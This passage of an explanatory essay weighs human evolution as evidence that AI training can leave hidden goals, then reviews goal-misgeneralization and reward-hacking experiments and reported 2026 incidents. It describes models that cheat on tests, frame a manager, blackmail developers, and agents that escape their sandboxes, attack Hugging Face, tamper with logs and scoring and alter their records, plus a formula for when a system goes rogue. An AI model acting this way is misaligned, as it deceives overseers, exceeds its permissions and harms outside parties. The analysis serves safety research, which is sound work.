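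If a model acquires the intended goal, its concepts should help it judge new options. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) summarizes an argument by Beren Millidge and others that people usually find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, someone can oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. A model that cared about what people want could therefore apply that concern to things nobody has yet been able to do, whereas a taste for sugar doesn't help people judge sucralose in this way. Byrnes doubts whether the concern would stay intact in a system whose ideas and options kept changing.

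### Is evolution like training, or like designing it?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the usual analogy between evolution and AI training compares the wrong processes. Evolution changed human genes over generations, while each person's brain learned from experience within a lifetime. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. Most of that learning is lost when the person dies. AI developers put most of their effort into training one large model, because working as evolution does would waste nearly all their computing power.

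Byrnes agrees that lifetime learning is the closer match to training. The table contrasts the usual analogy with his.

| In human history | If evolution is like training | If lifetime learning is like training |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | At most, an automated search for good training settings |
| Genome | The trained network | The program that trains the network |
| Learning in a lifetime | Whatever the system learns after training | Training |
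| Adult | The system in use | The trained system |

Pope views ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, so contraception is not a case of a trained system meeting a new option. A baby born today has roughly the same genes as a forager's baby, but it learns in a world that already contains contraceptives and unsurprisingly grows up to behave differently. This is a serious objection to step 5, which treats people before and after contraception as having the same goals. It also fits the evidence on family size, since people seem to learn how many children to have largely from those around them.

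The objection is weaker for sexual desire. Many of the women who took the pill in its first few years had grown up and married without it. In Pope's terms, each woman was a single training run that was given a new option, although she was also still learning. The generations that grew up with and without contraceptives inherited much the same interest in sex, so growing up with contraceptives did not create that interest.

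The warning also holds if lifetime learning is the better model for training, because animals can learn preferences that go wrong, as the pigeon and coot experiments showed. In that case, these experiments are more informative about AI than contraception is. Pope would not rely on them much either. He says being more informative than evolution is a very low bar, and he prefers evidence from AI systems themselves.

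He was mainly arguing against the claim that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. He thinks humans did so because culture let them keep some of what each generation had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 was passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Because developers aren't throwing away learning on that scale, he doesn't expect a similar jump. If he is right, AI systems should get new options more gradually than humans did, and developers would have more time to notice a mismatch.

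He allows for two exceptions, AI systems that do AI research and AI systems that gather their own training data. The second worries him more, because feedback could shift a system's values away from human ones. His account of human history is also open to question. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* cites Jan Kulveit's objection that nobody knows which human innovation made the difference. It might have been language, accurate imitation or new social structures. Without knowing which, we can't easily rule out an equivalent in AI development.

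### A designer who went away

Byrnes shares Pope's dissatisfaction with the evolution analogy and replaces it with a story. In it, a designer called Ev makes humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a brain that learns and innate rewards and penalties, such as a liking for sweet food and a dislike of pain. She tests her design in Africa, sees that it works and leaves.

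Some people now take drugs to suppress the hunger that natural selection gave them, and others care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Natural selection favored a taste for novelty because it led people to explore their surroundings, but people now also satisfy it by exploring video games indoors.

Unlike evolution, Ev can plan, and like an AI developer, she designs a learner and chooses its rewards. Her creations still surprise her, largely because they invented their own options. People made their own contraceptives, whereas mayflies had no part in building the road beside their creek. An AI system that can invent things might also create options for itself, and its developers could not have tested it on options that nobody had thought of.

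The story is fiction, so it adds no evidence to the human history it retells. But it helps isolate supervision as a difference that may matter a great deal, since AI developers need not leave their systems alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes doubts that testing a system before release can give high confidence. He has seen plenty of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he is still radically uncertain about what future humans will be like. He thinks supervising a system while it works would make a bigger difference. This would be difficult because a system able to run a company, for example, would have to keep working out things its supervisors did not know.

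### What breeders got from dogs

Selective breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does, because dog breeders continue to supervise the process. They choose which dogs have puppies and what conditions they live in, much as a developer chooses the training data and rewards. People have turned wolves into animals that mostly live peacefully with families, which is reassuring.

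Developers have an even more precise method than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and can then only choose among whole dogs, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter after each batch of training data. The developer also chooses what the system learns from, while a dog's brain has built-in rewards that the owner cannot change. In these respects, the differences between AI training and natural selection make an unwanted goal less likely.

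But breeders have also produced traits they did not want. They bred pugs and bulldogs for flat faces, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe. People bred border collies to herd sheep, but the dogs sometimes chase cars. This is a small case of mismatch, and it arose even though people had chosen which behaviour to reward.

Dogs also have very little power. Their owners decide what they eat, where they go and whether they breed, so a dog's good behaviour reflects choices among only a few options. Nobody knows what a dog would do if it could arrange the world to suit itself. It might look after its owner, or it might prefer a new one who played with it constantly. Dog breeding is therefore good evidence that people can shape how an animal behaves under supervision, but weak evidence about how it would behave unsupervised.

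*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean the room a learner has before something corrects it. Natural selection leaves animals an enormous amount of slack, because an animal learns all its life but selection responds only to how well it reproduces. A developer who scores every answer seems to leave an AI system little. A system that chose its own training data or changed how it learned would have much more, though nobody has a good way to measure slack.

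According to a comment beneath the essay, measuring the slack would not settle the dispute. Finding a lot of it would persuade people on Pope's side, but they don't expect to. Finding little would not reassure people on Yudkowsky and Soares's side, because they also doubt that developers can and will use their control well.

### What did selection want?

The comparisons so far assume that selection had an objective and that people departed from it. Kaj Sotala disputes this in a 2023 essay that Byrnes discusses, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. What selection favours depends on the conditions and can even reverse. Some bacteria, for example, make a poison and its antidote. The poison helps them when their neighbours lack the antidote. Once all the neighbours have it, making the poison wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop. On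 this view, selection under certain conditions gave people a liking for sweet food and for sex, and since people still have both likings, they have not departed from anything.

The warning about AI holds even without a single fixed target, as long as the drives are general enough to produce new kinds of behaviour when circumstances change. Curiosity, fear of death and concern for others once led people to find out which plants were safe to eat, and much later led them to eradicate smallpox, although selection had never favoured anyone for running a vaccination campaign.

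This is not necessarily worrying. A forager who had lost a child to disease would presumably have understood the smallpox campaign and approved of it. If an AI system's behaviour changed only in ways like that, its developers might be delighted. Sotala's objection therefore weakens the claim that human values have changed beyond recognition, but it does not undermine the case for mismatch, because a drive can stop serving fitness without changing.

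### Did evolution succeed?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) accepts that evolution has an objective, roughly the number of copies of human genes, and argues that people have achieved it spectacularly. There are now about eight billion of us, and by his measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He thinks Soares, in complaining about condoms, singles out one detail of the design and ignores the result. If intelligence often made species stop reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of extinct clever species, and we have found none.

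Commenters replied that evolution favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not larger populations as such. Suppose a population grows by 10% per generation. A new gene gives its carriers 5% more young than other animals, but it also harms every animal, carrier or not, and cuts the number of young by 20% once all animals carry it. Selection favours the gene throughout because its carriers always have more young than the rest. Once every animal carries it, each generation is 1.1 × 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.924 times the size of the last, so the population shrinks by about 8%.

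Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups, which can work against such genes, and that humans are successful by any reasonable measure. The second point is fair if success only means not dying out. But if success is relative, a species cannot succeed as a whole, because one person's genes can become more common only if someone else's become less common. The relevant test is whether people do what would spread their own genes, given their options, and many plainly don't.

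The missing ruins are weak evidence too. There may be none because intelligent species rarely die out, or because they rarely evolve. As far as anyone knows, ours is the only one that has evolved. Cannell himself notes that if our ancestors had died out, we would not be here to discuss it.

A more direct reply is that the number of people so far does not show what they would choose with more options, so good results under old options may not continue under new ones. The population grew largely because fewer people died young, and fertility has fallen sharply as people have gained more control over it. Commenters suggested that people might one day rewrite their genes or copy their minds into computers, leaving DNA behind. Cannell objected that these are only predictions, and that it is circular to assume a future disaster to show that evolution failed. These predictions are unconfirmed, as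 he says, but the fall in fertility has already happened, and in the Swedish records people with fewer children had lower long-term fitness.

Minds in computers also raise the question of what evolution's objective is. If people kept the information in their genes but stored it in a form other than DNA, evolution would have succeeded if its objective were to copy the information, but not if it were to copy DNA molecules. The history of life so far fits both objectives, so selection's objective can't be identified from that history either.

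Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Cannell would count it a partial success if only millions of people survived, in the flesh or in detailed simulations. A commenter guessed that the future would achieve about 1% of what was possible by evolution's standard and called that a failure, though Cannell could be describing the same future.

Carlsmith thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to act against people, even if its motives are otherwise strange and they would not be happy to see its goals pursued without limit. Image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no person would make. But he agrees that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and he thinks relying on them in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

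The human record is also an average over billions of people. A species can easily survive even if many of its members want no children. If a single AI system held most of the power, other systems with different goals would not make up for its faults.

One of the comments on Cannell's essay distinguishes three claims that evolution might support:

1. A system trained to achieve something will not necessarily want it. Evolution provides an example, since most people do not want to maximize their inclusive fitness.
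2. Such a system cannot want it. Evolution provides a probable counterexample, because among so many people at least one presumably does.
3. Without special precautions, such a system has some particular probability of failing catastrophically. The commenter refuses to give a figure without knowing how the system learns, and does not think evolution is similar enough to AI training to supply one.

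Step 6 requires only the first claim. To argue that a hidden goal is likely, one also needs the third claim, and must estimate the probability from evidence other than human evolution.

### Which steps survive

Most of these differences affect only how well the account of human evolution applies to AI. The exceptions are the objections about separate training runs and about selection's target, which bear on the account itself.

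| Difference or objection | Steps 1–4: contraception separated inherited drives from reproduction | Step 5: old behaviour had not revealed what people wanted | Step 6: good behaviour in training may hide an AI system's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training adjusts every parameter | Survive | Survives | Survives, but trainers can correct the errors they see more precisely |
| Language models learn human concepts early | Survive | Survives | Survives, but the intended goal is available, along with similar ones |
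| Developers choose the data and rewards and can intervene | Survive | Survives | Survives where developers cannot check the behaviour or do not foresee the option |
| Ancestral and modern people are separate training runs | Survive for sexual desire | Fails for goals that people learned later, such as wanting a small family | Survives as a possibility, but lifetime learning and AI experiments are better evidence for it |
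| Fitness was never a fixed target | Survive if step 1 says only that selection favoured traits that helped people reproduce at the time | Survives | Survives |
| There are eight billion people | Survive | Survives | Survives, but a hidden goal need not lead to disaster |

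## What AI systems have done when given new options

Human evolution can't show how often AI training produces hidden goals, but researchers can look for such goals directly by giving a trained system an option it has never had and seeing what it does. They have tested simple game-playing agents this way since 2021, and language models more recently. In July 2026, AI agents being tested also found options their testers had not meant to provide.

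### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a simple video game. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

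The agent still dodged enemies in the changed levels, so it had kept its skills. The reward was also correct, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this case to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues mention human evolution as a parallel, but their result doesn't depend on it. Throughout training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level had earned the same reward. Moving the coin separated the two, much as contraception separated sex from having children.

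The test does not show whether the agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimate was highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor kept going through it all 114 times. The two parts had learned different things from the same training, and neither had learned to value the coin.

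It is also unclear whether "go right" was a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose testing whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some reward or by fixed rules for moving. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was only 7% for a path that got stuck when the starting point changed. The calculation is impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun. An agent in that game that keeps running after it has passed through the wall looks rather like the goose that completes its egg-rolling motion without the egg.

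Later tests confirmed that the agent mostly ignores the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more varied training. Those trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using its location as a guide until the researchers had spread it over quite a large area.

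Trainers can use this remedy only if they know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got, helps. Regret is high where a proxy goal fails, so the method can find such levels even if no one has identified the proxy.

### Predicting preferences from training

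Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, mapped whole sets of preferences, whereas moving a coin tests one. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, and most of the agents then learned to find a second one. Next they tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

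The agents' choices between objects were largely consistent, even though nothing in their training had required them to make such choices. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing.

They could also predict preferences from an agent's training history. In their model, each colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its colour and shape values. Training on a target changes those values until the target is worth a fixed amount. Suppose this amount is 4, all values start at zero, and colour and shape share each increase equally.

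| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of a cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agent that trained on both targets still values red more than black. It already valued crosses when it met a black one, so it learned less about black. The model predicts that the agent would choose a red ring over a black one about 73% of the time, even though its latest training was on black.

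The full model also allows for features that agents learn faster or confuse with one another. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one target, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out training order predicted them almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

Brown and Young's agents all used one kind of network in one kind of maze, and the features that guide an agent's choices can change with the set-up. In their mazes, shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Even so, Brown and Young's results count against the idea that a trained system's goals are unpredictable in principle.

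### When cheating spreads

Language models have far more options than an agent in a maze. Some of the most worrying results concern reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program quit before its tests can run. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that allowed such cheating. The models had learned about the cheats from either their instructions or specially written documents. Golechha, Black and Bloom explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming.

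Those tests offered options that the programming tasks did not. In one, a model works as a trading assistant and learns that it will gain influence if the firm catches one more human manager breaking the rules, so it has a reason to invent a violation. In another, the model can use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that detects misconduct.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models. The models often learned to cheat, but their other behaviour varied a lot. A small model that had learned about the cheats from documents framed the manager in 65% of trials after one training run and in 39% after another. Its overall rates of misconduct were 12.8% and 10.0%. Some of this misconduct may not have come from cheating, because the model also drifted slightly towards misconduct when cheating was impossible.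 The largest model's misconduct increased little when it learned about the cheats from its instructions. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* likewise reports cheating that did not lead to serious misconduct.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with a larger model than the one that framed the manager so often. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it had a strong incentive to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, and their misconduct in other tests rose too. Models whose training instructions described cheating as acceptable also cheated, but their misconduct in other tests stayed about as low as that of models that never learned to cheat. Someone who saw only how often the models cheated could not have predicted this difference.

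Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from instructions known as inoculation prompts, so the prompts may work only for some models or tasks.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude to cheating before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find faults. The model then gave favorable answers about cheating, even when someone argued against it. Yet after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than cheating models trained without the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated attitudes can therefore be a poor guide to its behavior after further training.

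In another experiment, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views led the cheating models to express those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than break an existing one, such as the association between cheating and other bad behaviour. Models presumably learned that existing association from human writing. If so, the training rewards taught them to cheat, and text influenced what else they did.

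### Different motives, same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, explains how the same training could leave different motives in place. A motive gains influence over a system's behaviour if acting on it earns reward, so several motives can do equally well in training but lead to different behaviour later.

| Motive | Why it succeeds in training | Likely behaviour in use |
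|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something closely tied to it | Training selects for reward | Keeps doing whatever seems to earn reward |
| A long-term aim of the system's own | A high score keeps the system in use, where it can pursue the aim | Seeks power that would help with the aim |
| A patchwork of narrow motives | Each works in the situations that arose in training | Depends on the patchwork, but may resemble behaviour in training |

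The motive that developers intend may get less reward in training than any of these. If cheating sometimes gets more reward than following instructions, training will favour a system that cheats over one that obeys. But many current models probably finish training without learning certain cheats that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them, and they stay closer to the tendencies they learned from text.

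Mallen and Shlegeris describe an experiment that could distinguish between two of the possible motives, wanting reward and wanting to keep influence. Developers could credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful, when the system knows they will then try to train away its tendency to do it. A system that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the theory leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them.

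### Options nobody meant to provide

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. But about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized message board, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

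In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring program worked. About 700 agents took part. The agents' records are not fully reliable evidence of their motives, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. A LessWrong discussion of the report quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to join. In the same discussion, a critic objects to OpenAI's restrictions on the investigators' access.

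The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem later that month. Willison (2026) quotes its technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at two security challenges between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These actions failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off their filters against misuse. In the most serious case, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used false identities to press a maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, and when challenged, it altered the record of what it had done.

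The agents had options that their testers had not planned for, but those options may not have been entirely new to the agents. Their training data presumably described computer attacks, and their training may have included sandboxes with similar weaknesses. The incidents are therefore less clean tests of how a system responds to novelty than the moved coin is.

It is also uncertain whether the agents preferred cheating. If they could not solve the tasks honestly, they were like birds that nest in a hayfield because the meadow is full. The programming experiments have the same weakness, since Jose and Stastny's incorrect tests made honest work unrewarding. A better test of preference would be whether an agent still cheats on tasks it can easily solve honestly.

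The evidence for a goal is stronger, because agents that share information and work around obstacles for days are not merely repeating a routine. But they may have wanted to understand the scoring program only because this would raise their scores. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator's personal account, suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. Testers could check this with outcome devaluation, by telling the agents that their scores no longer counted. If the agents then stopped, they probably wanted the score.

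A desire for high scores would not be much of a hidden goal, because such training rewards high scores. The new options would mainly have shown how far the agents would go to get them.

The origin of the behaviour is also unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. Rewards may have taught the agents to pursue scores, and human writing may have given them ideas about how to attack a company or hide what they had done.

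### What a system will refuse to do

If the problem is how far a system will go, what matters is less the world it would ideally want than whether it rejects "rogue" options, Carlsmith's term for attempts to escape human control. He thinks this depends on four features of its motives:

- **Satisfaction** is how happy the system is with its best option that is not rogue.
- **Inhibition** is how averse it is to the means of going rogue, such as lying.
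- **Failure aversion** is how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt.
- **Ambition** is how much it wants the power that success would bring.

A simple rule shows how these might work together. Suppose that a system goes rogue when

*p* × ambition − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion − inhibition > satisfaction,

where *p* is its chance of success. Let ambition be 10, failure aversion 20, inhibition 3 and satisfaction 2. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is 5 − 10 − 3 = −8, so the system behaves well. With a 90% chance it is 9 − 2 − 3 = 4, and the system goes rogue although its motives have not changed. If its inhibition were 9, it would behave well even when success was certain, because 10 − 9 = 1 is less than 2.

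Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI system's good conduct with few options is weak evidence of good conduct with many, and the rule shows how they could be right. A system with a low chance of success may behave well only because the risk of failure deters it. They also expect an AI system to have many strange preferences, including at least one it could never fully satisfy, so more power would always be useful to it. A very capable system would have many routes to that power. If it were averse to lying, it might look for a way to take over without lying.

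Carlsmith takes the problem of alternative routes seriously, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI system could take over with almost no effort or risk. He is mainly concerned with systems of intermediate ability, which might well fail. For them, inhibitions and an aversion to failure could outweigh some ambition, especially if developers also limit their options. Even a system with a slightly different concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could be safe if that concept matches honesty in every dangerous situation the system actually meets.

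Developers could also try to satisfy an AI's unintended preferences. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some of these preferences to hunger, which need not be dangerous if it is easy to satisfy. An agent that only wanted a high score might be easy to satisfy, but developers would then need another way to get it to do the work.

The July incidents suggest that many agents had little inhibition about attacking a real company to improve a test result. The setting may have weakened their inhibition, since their task was to attack computer systems and they may have thought that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Carlsmith complains that people often treat bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence while ignoring good behaviour. By that standard, the 112 attempts in which the UK institute found no unsanctioned action are also evidence,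 though how strong it is depends on how many of them gave the agent an opportunity to misbehave.

Carlsmith points out that developers can't safely test whether an AI system would refuse a real chance to take control, because if it accepted, they might not get another try. They have to judge from safer situations, much as he is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him, though Bob has never had the chance. He hopes that researchers can study AI systems far more thoroughly than they can study people, by testing the systems in huge numbers of situations and seeing how each change in training affects their behaviour. Brown and Young's success in predicting the effects of a second stage of training modestly supports that hope, but a second target in a maze is a much smaller change than a real opportunity to take power.
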